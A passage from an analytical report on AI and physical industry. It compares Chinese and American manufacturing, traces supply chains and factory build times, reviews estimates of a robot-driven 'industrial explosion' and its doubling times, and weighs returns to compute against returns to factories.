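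A third measure, gross production, adds up the full price of everything factories sell, including parts they sell to each other. A $100 motor that goes into a $500 drone counts once as a motor and again as part of the drone. According to Baldwin's figures, China had 35 per cent of world gross production in 2020 (Geopolitical Economy Report) and 29 per cent of value added (Transcend). One would expect the gross share to be higher in a country whose factories buy many of their parts from one another.

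China was the largest exporter in nearly 60 per cent of product categories in 2024, according to Oxford Economics' *China up the value chain and deeper into export markets* (2026), but it also uses much of what it makes. Baldwin finds that its share of world exports of industrial parts and materials is only about half its share of output. Foreign factories therefore depend less on Chinese inputs than the headline shares suggest, although a few products, such as magnets, are clear exceptions.

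The mix of industries also matters. *The Hamilton Index, 2026* (Ostertag, 2026) compares countries' output in ten advanced industries for ITIF, a Washington think tank that favours industrial policy. In 2022, the latest year in the data, China had 24.9 per cent of the total and the United States 22.3 per cent. Nearly a third of the American output was software and other information services. Excluding these services, China's share rises to almost 29 per cent, while the American share has been between 17 and 19 per cent since 2011.

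China led in seven of the ten industries, with 42 per cent of basic metals, 39 per cent of electrical equipment and 33 per cent of machinery. America led in information services, medicines and the category that includes aircraft. Two of these three rely heavily on the software and research that McCormick and D'Amico think capable AI would turn into commodities. China's largest leads are in the industries that build power grids and other factories.

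### The supply chain layer by layer

AI that acts in the physical world needs robots to move, motors and batteries to power them, machine tools to shape their parts, and chips to run the software. The table lists the leading producers of each and what they still need from elsewhere.

| Layer | Who leads | What the leader needs from others |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial robots | China in use; Japan and China in manufacture | China buys many precision gears and complete robots from Japanese and European companies |
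| Humanoid robots | China, by number built | AI chips designed in America, and some precision parts |
| Motors and magnets | China | Some rare-earth ore, notably from Myanmar |
| Batteries | China | Lithium from Australia and Chile, cobalt from Congo, nickel from Indonesia |
| Machine tools | China by volume; Japan, Germany and Switzerland in precision | China imports its most precise machines and many of their controllers |
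| Drones | China, in commercial drones and most parts | Some chips and image sensors |
| Grid equipment | China by volume | A few specialised transformer parts |
| Advanced chips | Taiwan | Dutch printing machines, Japanese materials, American designs and design software |

China leads where a product is fairly well understood and scale keeps costs down. Its weaknesses are mostly in a small number of very precise machines and components, which Japan, Taiwan, South Korea and a few European countries make. Production in most layers is concentrated in a few countries, as the third premise requires, but the countries differ between layers, and none has the whole chain.

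Statistics are best for industrial robots. China installed 59 per cent of the world's new ones in 2025, up from the 54 per cent that Graylin cited for 2024. Its factories had about 2 million robots in 2024, roughly 4.5 times as many as Japan's, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026). The world total reached 5 million in 2025. Installations rose 12 per cent in the United States that year but fell 19 per cent in Japan. They also fell 11 per cent in the EU, according to Popa's *'Europe is moving ahead more slowly'* (2026).

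These figures count robots by where they are installed, which is not always where they are made. Chinese companies supplied 195,000 of the robots installed in China in 2025, or 55 per cent. Their sales rose by 15 per cent, while those of foreign suppliers rose by 27 per cent, according to Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026). China thus became slightly more dependent on foreign robots. Carmakers installed 38 per cent more robots than the year before, and metal and machinery companies installed 44 per cent more. The latter matter most for future capacity because they make the equipment that other factories use.

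Humanoid robots are at a much earlier stage. China-US Focus' *The Robot Revolution is Upon Us* (2026) says they are starting work in controlled settings such as factories, or in simple roles like greeting visitors. It names only China, the United States, Western Europe, Japan and South Korea as serious competitors. The German Marshall Fund's *The AI Race Enters the Physical World* argues that the United States leads in language models and China in the industrial base for AI that acts in the world. It puts private investment in AI in 2025 at $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China. These figures exaggerate the gap because the Chinese state funds much AI and robotics itself, but American developers clearly have far more money to spend on the software that controls robots.

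Russia's experience since 2022 suggests that precision machine tools are hard to replace. After Western sanctions cut off many suppliers, Russian companies increased the domestic share of their equipment purchases from a third to 53 per cent. Yet 52 per cent of companies cannot find a domestic alternative to foreign machine tools, and full independence is still seven to ten years away, according to Aris. The figures come from Kyrylo Shevchenko, a former governor of Ukraine's central bank, who is not a neutral observer of Russia. Still, Russia has not yet closed the gap, despite strong reasons to hurry, a large engineering tradition and, for much of this period, free access to capable open-weight models.

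China has a comparable problem with chips. It imported about $227 billion more in integrated circuits than it exported in 2024, and it still buys essential chip-making equipment abroad. CSIS reports that China's first large domestic airliner, the C919, also relies heavily on parts from the United States and other countries.

America's lead in compute also depends on foreign factories. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) uses the Federal Reserve's economic model to estimate how much the data-centre boom has added to American output. It assumes that 75 per cent of the spending above its earlier trend goes on imports. The share is close to 90 per cent for computers, 80 per cent for communications equipment and about 10 per cent for construction. By the third quarter of 2026 the extra spending had reached 1.3 per cent of GDP, but imported equipment made up about 1 point of that, so the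 data-centre boom by itself has raised American GDP by only 0.3 per cent.

The 75 per cent figure is an assumption, but Furman thinks the trade data could support a higher one. Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) likewise describes chips, servers and networking equipment that America does not make. Most of this hardware comes from Taiwan, Mexico and South-East Asia, so America depends mainly on factories in friendly countries. A war over Taiwan would still interrupt the supply of the machines that American AI runs on.

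### One fast factory and one slow one

Tesla began building its Shanghai car plant in January 2019 and delivered the first cars, to its own employees, on 30 December that year. Few large factories have been built so quickly. The city government wanted the plant and approved it fast, Chinese banks lent the money, and the region had many experienced builders and makers of car parts.

Tesla also knew exactly what it was going to build. It had started making the Model 3 in California in July 2017 and struggled for about a year before reaching 5,000 cars a week. The Shanghai plant copied a car and a process that already worked, and it imported most of its parts at first. It shows how fast a company can reproduce a factory when knowledge, suppliers and permission are all available. Gavekal reports that the plant now makes twice as many vehicles per worker as Tesla's plants in California, though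 part of the difference could be that the plants make different shares of each car themselves.

The chip manufacturer TSMC announced a plant in Arizona in May 2020 and began construction in 2021. It planned to start production in 2024, but in July 2023 it postponed this to 2025, saying it could not find enough skilled workers to install its equipment. It sent technicians from Taiwan to help and began volume production in late 2024, about four and a half years after the announcement. By then, TSMC's plants in Taiwan had been producing a more advanced generation of chips for two years.

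A chip plant is far more complicated than a car plant, so not all of the difference is due to the country. TSMC's plant in Kumamoto, Japan, is a fairer comparison. The company started building it in April 2022 and reached volume production in December 2024. That took two years and eight months, nearly a year less than the same stages took in Arizona. The Kumamoto plant makes older and simpler chips, which probably explains some of the gap, but Japan also had builders and suppliers with experience of chip plants.

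Permits and power connections can delay a new factory before construction begins. Construction takes a year or two in these cases, depending on the building. Workers then install and adjust the machines, and engineers run trial production until few enough products are defective. Each step goes faster with suppliers nearby, because an engineer who finds a badly made part in the morning can visit the supplier that afternoon.

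The unwritten know-how that McCormick and D'Amico emphasise also causes delay. A technician may recognise a worn bearing by its sound, for example. Companies usually pass on such knowledge by having new staff work beside experienced ones, which is partly why TSMC had to fly people to Arizona. A fifth plant is therefore much quicker than the slow first one, which is the main reason to expect an American factory boom to start slowly and then speed up, as Metz expects for drones.

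Furman finds that US spending on factory construction fell by 22 per cent over the past year, after adjusting for construction costs. Some of this decline was to be expected, because federal subsidies had produced an unusual number of new chip and battery plants that are now nearing completion. But Furman also finds that private investment other than data centres and their equipment fell from 16.8 per cent of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1 per cent. He notes that strong demand leads the Federal Reserve to raise interest rates, which makes other investment more expensive. The AI boom may therefore be delaying some of the factories that America would need to use AI in the physical world.

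### Which delays cheap cognition can shorten

Suppose a plant takes four years: 12 months for design and permits, 20 for construction, eight for installing machines, and eight for trial production. If AI cut design and permits to four months and halved trial production, the plant would be ready in three years. Even if AI eliminated both steps, construction and installation would still take 28 months. To save more time, AI would have to change how people build, for example by designing a plant as modules that other factories make in advance, or control robots that do the building.

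The evidence is most encouraging for design. In 2025 the carmaker BMW described using a digital copy of its plants to check whether a new model would pass through the production line without hitting anything. Engineers used to check this by moving a real car body through the line, which took almost four weeks. The simulation takes three days, and BMW expects such methods to cut the cost of production planning by up to 30 per cent. These are the company's own figures for one stage of a larger process. BMW also already had the plants, measurements and engineers, while a company building its first factory would have less to simulate.

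AI can help less with permits. It can draft an environmental assessment in hours, but a government must still read it, hear objections and decide, and opponents can use the same AI to write longer objections. Local opposition and waits for grid connections have delayed American data centres even though their owners have the world's best AI. Governments can speed up permits without AI by changing their rules, as Shanghai's treatment of Tesla illustrates.

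The evidence from working factories is mixed. In 2024 Chang'an, a Chinese carmaker, opened a highly automated plant in Chongqing with more than 2,000 robots working together. China-US Focus puts the saving in production costs at 20 per cent. That is a large advantage in a business with thin margins, but it combines the effects of software, robots and a new building, so it is impossible to tell how much is due to AI.

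*The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, a broader 2025 study by Kristina McElheran and colleagues, found in Census Bureau data from 2017 and 2021 that American manufacturers became less productive and less profitable in the short run after adopting industrial AI. The losses were concentrated among older businesses. Early adopters that survived grew faster later on. The AI in the study was much weaker than today's, and better models may require less adjustment. But the losses came from changing how a factory works, and a factory using a more capable model would still need to retrain staff, move machines and hold extra stock while it adjusts to the new process.

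It is uncertain how far AI can relieve shortages of skilled labour. If a model could use video from a headset camera to guide an ordinary electrician through installing a chip-making machine, the shortage that delayed the Arizona plant would ease considerably. The model could also record what experienced technicians do, preserving knowledge that was never in a manual. However, most of the people and machines it would need to learn from are in countries that already have the industry. The German Marshall Fund also cautions that robustness in the real world does not match benchmark results, and mistakes with chip-making machines are expensive.

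The robot industry does not expect a sudden change. The International Federation of Robotics predicts that AI will make robots more capable and easier to program, and so cheaper to deploy. Yet it forecasts that annual installations will grow only from 655,000 in 2026 to 806,000 in 2029, or about 7 per cent a year. Industry forecasts tend to extend recent trends and would probably miss a breakthrough in robotics, but this one suggests that robot makers have not yet seen orders that would point to one.

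China can use the same tools to build its factories faster, so cheap cognition may shorten construction times everywhere without narrowing the gap between countries. To overtake China in total output, the United States would have to speed up more than China does. But it needs only a few plants to make enough magnets for its own army, and getting them a year earlier is valuable however many China builds in the meantime.

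## How fast robots could multiply and whether an early industrial lead would last

If robots could build factories and more robots, industry could grow exponentially. A country that leads in AI might then need only a few years to build the kind of industrial base that took China two decades, though China would start with more factories.

*The Industrial Explosion*, by Forethought researchers Davidson and Hadshar (2025), describes how such an explosion could happen. They call it a rough research note and say they are less confident than usual in its methods and conclusions.

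### From AI supervisors to robot factories

Davidson and Hadshar expect AI to automate mental work before physical work. Mental work leaves far more data to learn from, and a developer can run millions of copies of a new AI at once, while making millions of humanoid robots would take years even with a perfect design. They divide what follows into three stages.

In the first stage, AI directs human workers. An AI system can watch a mechanic work through a phone's camera and microphone and advise on the next step. It can also use the data to improve the whole factory or to coordinate a large project as it changes. This doesn't require better robots, but the gain happens only once, because there is a limit to how efficiently people can work.

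In the second stage, robots and other machines replace human workers in every physical task, including making robots. A group of factories can together make every machine in the group, although no single robot copies itself. Output can then keep doubling without more workers, so the natural measure of speed is the doubling time.

The third stage is nanotechnology, in which machines far smaller than today's build things atom by atom. Small objects are quicker to make, and some bacteria double within hours. Davidson and Hadshar put the shortest plausible doubling time at days or weeks, because fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks. A reader of *The Industrial Explosion* objected that evolution may not have found the fastest design. Nobody has built such machines, so this stage is of little use in predicting which country will lead in the next decade.

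### How large the first gain could be

Davidson and Hadshar multiply three factors to estimate that AI direction could raise physical output about tenfold. The best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average worker, so good advice might double output. The best firms are about three times as productive as the average firm, so good management might triple it. Moving office workers into manual jobs might double it again. The product is 12, which they round to 10.

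Studies of workers and firms support the spread assumed in the first two factors, but the idea that AI could bring everyone up to the top is a guess. The third factor is also a guess, and it is slightly higher than Kording and Marinescu's estimate that moving every worker into physical production would add about 70 per cent.

The factor of three for better management looks much too high. In *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), a series based on American government data, Damon Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, reports that a manufacturing plant at the 90th percentile produces only about 50 per cent more from the same inputs than the average plant. He attributes about a third of the spread between plants to factors AI could plausibly improve, such as management and research, and the rest to factors such as location and measurement error. Closing a third of the gap would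 raise the average plant's output by about 17 per cent. With that figure and Kording and Marinescu's 70 per cent, the total gain is about fourfold (2 × 1.17 × 1.7).

Davidson and Hadshar could also be underestimating the gain from copying the best workers' methods, because they assume that ability follows a bell curve. If a few workers are many times better than the rest, as the researcher David Manheim suggested in reply, the gain would be larger. Such large differences are more likely among welders and repair technicians than among people on an assembly line, who all work at the speed of the line. Either way, a factory that makes four times as much needs roughly four times the steel and electricity.

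### Why the first doubling might take a year

Davidson and Hadshar estimate the first doubling time of an automated economy in two ways, one of which compares what factories produce with what they are worth. In 2022 American manufacturers produced $2.60 of value for every $5.40 of buildings and equipment they owned. If all that output were buildings and equipment, manufacturers' stock of them would double in about two years. Davidson and Hadshar guess that good AI management would make this two to four times faster, which gives a year or less. The estimate leaves out the cost of labour, which they assume is smaller than the savings from working day and night.

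The other method estimates how soon a robot could pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works three times as many hours and twice as well would do work worth $240,000 a year, so if it costs $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. But the robots would also need new factories, and building them quickly is expensive, so Davidson and Hadshar lengthen the estimate to one or two years. They then shorten it to about a year, assuming that half the cost of a robot today is human mental work. These numbers are rough. Davidson and Hadshar trust this method less, and they end their appendix by putting the first doubling at "a few years".

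Binder's more careful calculation in *The AI Industrial Explosion* uses data on what each of 398 American industries buys from the others, because a car plant cannot produce the steel mills and power stations it depends on. He calculates how fast all the industries could grow together if robots did the work and all output went into growth. The table gives his results for plants that run around the clock, adding one complication at a time.

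| What the calculation includes | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| Free labour | 10 months |
| The cost of robots and computers | 10.5 months |
| Costlier mining and a switch from fossil fuels | 12 months |
| Delays in construction | 14 months |
| People consuming part of the output | 26 months |

These results support a doubling time of one to two years, given full automation and the right mix of industries. The United States is far from that mix. Machinery makes up 1.1 per cent of its output today, compared with 17 per cent in the mix that would grow fastest, and basic metals make up 0.6 per cent, compared with 6.7 per cent. Binder estimates in *The AI Industrial Explosion* that even with full automation, America would need about four years to double its energy output, and about two more to double it again.

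China would probably need less time, because it already leads the world in basic metals and machinery. Binder had no reliable Chinese data, but in a reply to readers of *The AI Industrial Explosion* he said he expected China's growth rate to be somewhat higher than America's, because Chinese industry uses more labour and less equipment.

### Whether doubling would speed up

Producers usually find cheaper methods as they make more. If robots become half as expensive to make, the same factories can make twice as many, and the doubling time halves. Davidson and Hadshar have no trustworthy data on how quickly robot costs fall, so they use data from elsewhere. Halving costs has taken about three doublings of research spending in the aggregate economy, two to ten doublings of production in energy industries, and only a fifth of a doubling for computer chips. They guess that it will take one to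 five doublings for robots.

The choice matters a great deal. Suppose the first doubling takes 12 months and each later one shortens at a steady rate.

| Doublings needed to halve the cost | Time to grow about a thousandfold |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 years |
| 3 | 4.4 years |
| 5 | 5.8 years |
| 10 | 7.5 years |
| Cost never falls | 10 years |

There is good reason to doubt that these learning curves apply, because they measure cost in money or research effort, while the speed at which factories multiply depends on how much equipment, material and time each new one takes. Binder finds that the rate at which American industry could reproduce itself has more than halved since 1947, even though many goods have become far cheaper. Companies had been saving on labour by buying more machines. With robots doing the work, they would try to save on machines instead, and experience might then shorten the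 doubling time.

Some of that saving would require no new technology. Binder estimates that an automated economy could double in four to eight months by leaving out offices and other things that exist for human workers, using cheaper equipment that wears out sooner, and reviving some older production methods. Davidson and Hadshar warn that a single type of equipment with a poor learning curve could hold back everything else. For example, robots might become cheap very quickly while transformers or furnaces do not.

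### What robots can do outside demonstrations

All these estimates assume robots that can do any manual job, which no robot in 2026 can. In *Where Autonomy Works*, Rivière and Denain (2026) assessed robots on 14 tasks for Epoch AI. Robots were good at moving around and at picking up varied objects in warehouses. Amazon's Vulcan arm picks up warehouse items at nearly human speed and calls a person when it gets stuck.

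Robotic assembly was still mostly confined to the laboratory. One exception was at the Chinese battery maker CATL, which says its humanoid robots plug connectors into battery packs at human speed and succeed 99 per cent of the time. In the best attempt at assembling flat-pack furniture, a robot held one type of plank in place while a person drove the screws.

Rivière and Denain think the main obstacle is transfer, the ability to do a task with new objects or in a new place without retraining. A company can design a warehouse around its robots, but it can't do the same with a building site, which changes every day. This is a serious problem for an industrial explosion, because construction makes up almost a fifth of output in Binder's fastest-growing economy.

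Transfer has improved since then. The Californian company Figure tested its robots on tidying, folding towels and making beds in 30 homes that were new to them. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that the robots completed the whole task in 56 per cent of trials, compared with 9 per cent for a model trained without Figure's data on human behaviour. The difference suggests that such data matters a great deal.

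CATL's 99 per cent success rate is impressive for one job but too low to run a long production line without people nearby. *Capability Thresholds and Manufacturing Topology* (Fang, Tao and Li, 2026) calculates that if each station on a 50-station line succeeds in 99 per cent of cycles, the whole line gets through a cycle without a failure only 61 per cent of the time. At 99.9 per cent per station, that rises to 95 per cent.

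Slower robots also take longer to pay for themselves. In an hour-long demonstration, Figure's robot sorted packages at about a quarter of the speed of an average worker. If it worked 20 hours a day at that speed, it would do about five hours of human work, or five-eighths of an eight-hour shift. If a full-time worker costs $40,000 a year, a $100,000 robot working at that rate would take four years to pay for itself, compared with five months in Davidson and Hadshar's example.

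Companies are nonetheless making many more humanoid robots. Counterpoint Research reports that more than 38,000 shipped in the first three quarters of 2026, according to the industry news site HumanoidMegaHub. That is over twice Epoch AI's estimate for all of 2025. But most of the third-quarter growth came from theme parks, shops and public venues, and car factories are still experimenting. Audi's trial of humanoids that sort parts for assembly is a proof of concept, according to Le Fil Robotique's *Audi teste des robots humanoïdes mobiles* (2026).

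### Software, hardware or data

If control software is what holds robots back, cheap machine cognition might remove the obstacle quickly, as Binder (2026) argues in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*. People have handled radioactive material with remote-controlled arms since the late 1940s, and surgeons have operated through machines. A machine that can do skilled work under human control should be able to do the same work under the control of a sufficiently capable AI. Similarly, Tesla's humanoid robots served drinks in 2024, apparently with people steering them. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, the robots' hardware was good enough for bartending, but their software was not.

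The argument is sound for many tasks, but the hardware may still not be good enough for cheap production. Remote handling of radioactive material was worth paying for even when it was slow, whereas a factory robot also has to be fast, durable and inexpensive.

Data is a separate obstacle. Language models learned from text that was already on the internet, but robots need measurements of touch, movement and contact with objects. Stanford (2026) describes collecting this data as slow, expensive and a significant bottleneck. Deepak Pathak, head of the robotics company Skild, says whoever deploys robots first will win, because robots at work produce the data that improves the next version (Fortune, 2026). If he is right, China has an advantage because it has the most factories where robots could work. An AI that learned new physical skills from a few examples, as people do, would largely remove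 that advantage.

Software and data are probably the main limits today. If those limits disappeared, the next would be how fast companies can manufacture robots. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, suppose that robots suddenly become capable of most manual work at the end of 2027. They think the world could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. The tightest constraint is the supply of precision reducers, the gears that let a small motor move a heavy limb. Each humanoid needs 20 to 40 of them, and current world production would be enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year.

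Those forecasts assume that people run the expansion, and they mostly leave out robots that help to build robots. They are also based on past emergencies, such as the Second World War and the war in Ukraine, in which annual growth multiples typically rose by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2. American fighter production, for example, went from growing 1.25-fold a year to 2.8-fold. The market for robots that could replace most manual workers would be much larger than the markets in those emergencies, but governments at war could also order car companies to make aircraft.

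Jones and Tonetti would object that the tasks robots cannot do will hold back the rest. Binder replies that if people still had to do one task in 20, the workers freed from the other 19 could take it over, and production could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. This is correct if nearly anyone can learn the remaining task. If the task is installing chip-making machines, a shortage of skilled workers like the one that delayed TSMC in Arizona would come much sooner.

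### Whether materials would run short

Davidson and Hadshar doubt that materials would stop an industrial explosion, because past shortages have led people to find substitutes, use less or mine more. Binder's figures mostly support them. Mining is about 1 per cent of American output, so even large increases in its costs have a small effect. Binder expects copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines to need two to three times as much equipment per tonne over the first several doublings. Together with smaller increases for iron and other ores, this would reduce a growth rate of 79 per cent a year by about two percentage points.

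Oil is the exception, because building an economy four times as large with today's methods would use up most of the remaining reserves. Industry would have to switch to electricity. With solar power and four hours of battery storage, Binder's estimate of the doubling time rises from about 10 months to 18. Binder agreed with a reader that four hours of storage would not be enough, so the doubling time is probably longer than that. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder also designs a very light solar power system that could generate as much energy within days as it took to make, but it depends on types of solar cell that nobody yet makes at scale.

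Rapid growth is more doubtful for chips. One reader thought doubling advanced chip production every year would be very hard. Binder answered that chips are a small part of the equipment an automated economy needs, but he had not studied the question in detail. Slow production of even a small part of that equipment can delay the whole expansion, as with precision gears.

Binder's model also treats each country as a closed economy with all the minerals it needs, but even China has to import some. A country that wanted to double its industry every year would have to persuade its foreign suppliers to expand their mining just as fast. Shortages could therefore slow one country's growth long before the world ran out of any mineral.

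### Whether the leader stays ahead

Suppose one country has ten times as many automated factories as another. If both double at the same speed, the larger country stays ten times ahead forever, and the absolute gap becomes enormous. The smaller country can catch up only by growing faster. The time this takes is

t = log₂(10) / (1/R − 1/L)

where R is the rival's doubling time and L is the leader's. The logarithm is about 3.32, the number of doublings that make a tenfold difference. If the leader doubles every 12 months and the rival every 9, the rival needs about 120 months, or 10 years. If the rival doubles every 6 months, it needs 40 months, or 3.3 years.

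| Years from the start | Rival's stock as a share of the leader's, doubling every 9 months | Doubling every 6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 16% | 40% |
| 3 | 20% | 80% |
| 5 | 32% | 320% |
| 10 | 101% | |

The ten-year case probably could not happen. By then the leader would have grown a thousandfold. If the leader were China, and its electricity use grew in proportion, it would need about 1,200 terawatts. Solar panels that convert a quarter of the sunlight could not supply that even if they covered the whole country. Physical limits would slow the leader first, and the rival would then close the gap.

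A tenfold gap also overstates China's lead over the United States on some measures. China installs about nine times as many industrial robots a year, but its manufacturing sector is only 60 per cent larger than America's. If a leader started 60 per cent ahead and doubled every 12 months, a rival that doubled every 9 months would catch up in about two years. The right measure is probably the stock of machinery, metals and construction capacity that can make more factories. By that measure, the gap is larger than 60 per cent but well short of tenfold.

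Timing also matters. Binder notes that a two-year head start in an economy that doubles every year means four times the production. Suppose the smaller country leads in AI and automates two years before the larger one, whose production stays flat until then. If the smaller country's production doubles every 9 months and the larger one's doubles every year, the smaller country catches up four years after it starts, instead of the ten it would need if both started together. With a head start of six months, which is closer to the present American lead in AI models, it still needs about eight and a half years. A short lead in AI therefore helps much less than a lasting advantage in growth.

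A rival would probably struggle to keep such an advantage. To double every 6 months while the leader takes 12, it would need much better production methods for over three years, and the leader would have a strong reason to copy them. Robots and machine tools are also easier to buy and take apart than a closed AI model is to steal.

Production experience could widen the leader's lead. A country with ten times as many robots as its rival is 3.3 doublings ahead. If costs halve every three doublings and each country learns only from its own production, the rival's costs are about 2.2 times the leader's. The rival's robot stock would then double every 26 months, while the leader's would double every 12. If knowledge spreads freely, both stocks grow at the same rate and the ratio stays at ten to one.

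The largest differences in growth may come from how much output governments decide to reinvest. In Binder's example, two equal countries can both grow by 80 per cent a year, but one reinvests everything and the other only half. After two years the first produces twice as much as the second. Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a podcast with Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill, raises the possibility that authoritarian governments have a structural advantage in reinvestment, and that one of them could lose the race to AGI but still take the industrial lead. A government that can hold down consumption and override local opposition could build faster. China already invests a much larger share of its income than the United States does, so reinvestment is more likely to extend China's industrial lead than to end it.

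### Whether automated factories would move

Fang and colleagues argue that capable robots would change where companies build factories. Companies have long chosen places where labour is cheap and plentiful. As robots take over the work, labour costs would matter less, while energy and closeness to customers would matter more. Robots that can switch between products in minutes would also make small factories profitable. A factory without workers needs no housing, schools or hospitals nearby, so a company could build it in a desert, where solar power is cheap and the dry air is good for machines.

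Fang and colleagues estimate that robots can do 70 per cent of handling work in electronics, by value, and that assembly would start to move towards customers once the share reaches about 92 per cent, which they expect in five to eight years. They expect the change to take 10 to 15 years for aircraft and 8 to 18 for food processing. They describe their thresholds as order-of-magnitude estimates and have not tested them against data. All three researchers work with a robotics company, and their main example of a promising location is the part of Colorado where two of them have university posts.

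The argument is most convincing for industries that moved in search of low wages. Garment makers went to Bangladesh because sewing soft cloth requires human hands. People's Daily Online's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026) describes how robots struggle even to separate two pieces of fabric, because too much force distorts the cloth and too little fails to grip it. The Chinese company Aitu is developing robots for garment factories. If such robots can do this well, Bangladesh has much more to lose than China, whose main advantages are its suppliers and its scale.

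Small factories would also spread less widely than the paper suggests. Suppose a plant cost $8 million to build and equip, and switching it to a new model costs another $4 million. If it earns $100 per unit before fixed costs, it must sell 120,000 units to cover both. If flexible robots made switching free, it would still have to sell 80,000. Free switching would hardly reduce the number of units a smelter or chip plant must sell, because nearly all of its fixed cost is equipment.

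Fang and colleagues' formula for choosing a site includes labour, transport, land, energy, customers and regulation, but has no term for nearby suppliers or experienced engineers. They acknowledge that their model does not fully capture path dependence, the tendency of an industry to stay where it first grew. Denain and Rivière find that path dependence matters for robot production too. Chinese makers of precision gears work in the same industrial clusters as robot assemblers and their customers, and can improve their products far faster than Japanese competitors whose partners are more scattered. New factories usually take 10 to 12 months in China and two years or more in most Western countries.

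Old industrial regions can still help a country that is behind. Converting a car plant takes 6 to 10 months in the United States, and Denain and Rivière consider this the quickest way for Western countries to add robot factories. Tesla is converting a former car plant in Fremont, California, to make its humanoid robots, and other robotics companies have settled nearby. In September the Chinese company UBTech opened a factory that should eventually make over 10,000 robots a year (Le Fil Robotique, *UBTECH met en service la super usine intelligente de robots humanoïdes*, 2026). The factory is in Liuzhou, which was already a car-making city. So far, robot makers are choosing places with an industrial past, even though their robots may one day let other companies build factories in the desert.

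## Returns to compute, returns to factories, and who keeps the gains

A government with money to invest can buy AI chips or build factories. Which adds more to the country's output depends on how many of each it already has and what other countries will sell it.

### What one more unit adds

Kording and Marinescu's production function gives a rough answer for a country that does not trade. The table uses the earlier version, with an elasticity of 0.5 and equal weights for intelligence and physical production.

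| Country | Intelligence | Physical production | Output | Gain from one more unit of intelligence | Gain from one more unit of physical production |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI leader | 100 | 1 | 1.98 | 0.0002 | 1.94 |
| Industrial country | 1 | 10 | 1.82 | 1.52 | 0.02 |
| Balanced country | 10 | 10 | 10.0 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Poor country | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

The AI leader and the industrial country each gain most from the input they are short of. The poor country gains very little from one unit of either alone, but one unit of each would raise its output from 0.1 to 1.1.

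A unit of factory capacity may cost far more than a unit of intelligence. The AI leader has 100 times as much intelligence as physical production. In this version of the formula, the ratio between the gains from adding one unit of each is the square of the ratio between the stocks, so another unit of production adds 10,000 times as much as another unit of intelligence. Factories are therefore the leader's better investment unless they cost more than 10,000 times as much per unit.

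By the same arithmetic, if intelligence became 100 times cheaper, a country should use only ten times as much of it per factory, so its spending on intelligence would fall by 90% relative to its spending on factories.

So far, spending has risen instead. *Measuring the AI Economy* (2026), published by the Bank of Canada, estimates that American spending on AI compute grew by over 140 per cent a year in 2024 and 2025, while quality-adjusted AI output grew by over 2,000 per cent a year. Together, these rates imply that the price of AI output fell to about a ninth of its previous level each year. Some of the spending goes to training and research, which investors fund in the hope of later income. But the figures also suggest that people keep finding new work for AI as it improves, which a formula with fixed weights leaves out. While that continues, the return to more compute will probably fall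 much more slowly than the table implies.

### What a country can buy abroad

Trade makes it less important to own the scarce input. Suppose the AI leader can rent a unit of foreign factory capacity for 0.3 a year. Building its own unit then saves it 0.3 a year in rent rather than adding 1.94 in output, because it could have had that output by renting. A domestic unit is worth the full 1.94 only if foreigners stop selling. If the government puts the chance of that at 10 per cent in any year, a domestic unit is worth about 0.46 a year on average, so paying 50 per cent more for domestic production could be reasonable insurance.

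Most of the equipment AI needs is for sale in several countries. *Mapping AI Economic Complexity* (2026) examines trade in 103 categories of "AI-enabling" goods, which made up about an eighth of world exports in 2023. China specialised in 66 of them, Japan in 64, Germany in 61, the United States in 53, Taiwan in 52, South Korea in 40 and Italy in 35. On average, three or four of these seven economies specialised in each category. But the categories are broad, so one with many suppliers may still include a particular machine that only one company makes.

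### Two models that favour compute

Two models of AI and growth imply much larger returns to compute than the table does. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) simulates a world economy in which spending on chips and research lets AI do a growing share of all tasks. A single imaginary planner divides each year's output among consumption, chips, research and ordinary physical capital such as factories.

In the model from *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025), the planner would have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, or 24 per cent of world output. That is about 37 times what the biggest American technology companies are likely to spend on computing clusters this year. The sum is so large because workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, and getting machines that could do all their work sooner would justify an enormous outlay. Allowing for uncertainty, and for research benefits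 that go to other firms, lowers the figure to about 15 per cent of world output. Potlogea and Ho can't fully explain why actual investment is so much lower. They also consider the model's forecast of 23 per cent growth in 2027 extremely unlikely.

In *GATE*, building factories quickly costs extra. With one plausible setting, expanding the stock of physical capital by 10 per cent in a year raises the price of the new capital by 10 per cent, and doubling the stock doubles the price. This slows growth but does not cap output, because the elasticity of substitution between labour and physical capital is 1. The model also does not distinguish manual from mental tasks, so with enough chips AI eventually does manual work too, without a separate stock of robots. *GATE* acknowledges that this distinction is likely to matter a great deal.

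The second model, from RAND's *Quantifying AI’s Economic Potential* (Sytsma 2025), compares an economy in which AI only assists people with one in which AI agents can replace them. In the model, the economy with agents grows 3.8 percentage points a year faster on average between 2025 and 2045, with a median difference of 2.6 points. The largest gains come only once agents make up more than 90 per cent of researchers.

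Sytsma treats compute and physical capital as separate stocks, with compute determining how many agents the economy can run. Physical capital has a weight of 0.35, again with an elasticity of 1, so 100 times as much labour using the same machines would produce about 20 times as much output. In Kording and Marinescu's formula with an elasticity of 0.5, 100 times as much intelligence less than doubles output.

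The two most important factors in Sytsma's results are how many agents a unit of compute can run and what share of GDP goes into compute. This is weaker evidence for buying chips than it seems, because a factor that varies more across the simulations will usually explain more of the differences in the results. The first factor varied 1,000-fold and the second 33-fold, while the overall saving rate varied only between 20 and 30 per cent.

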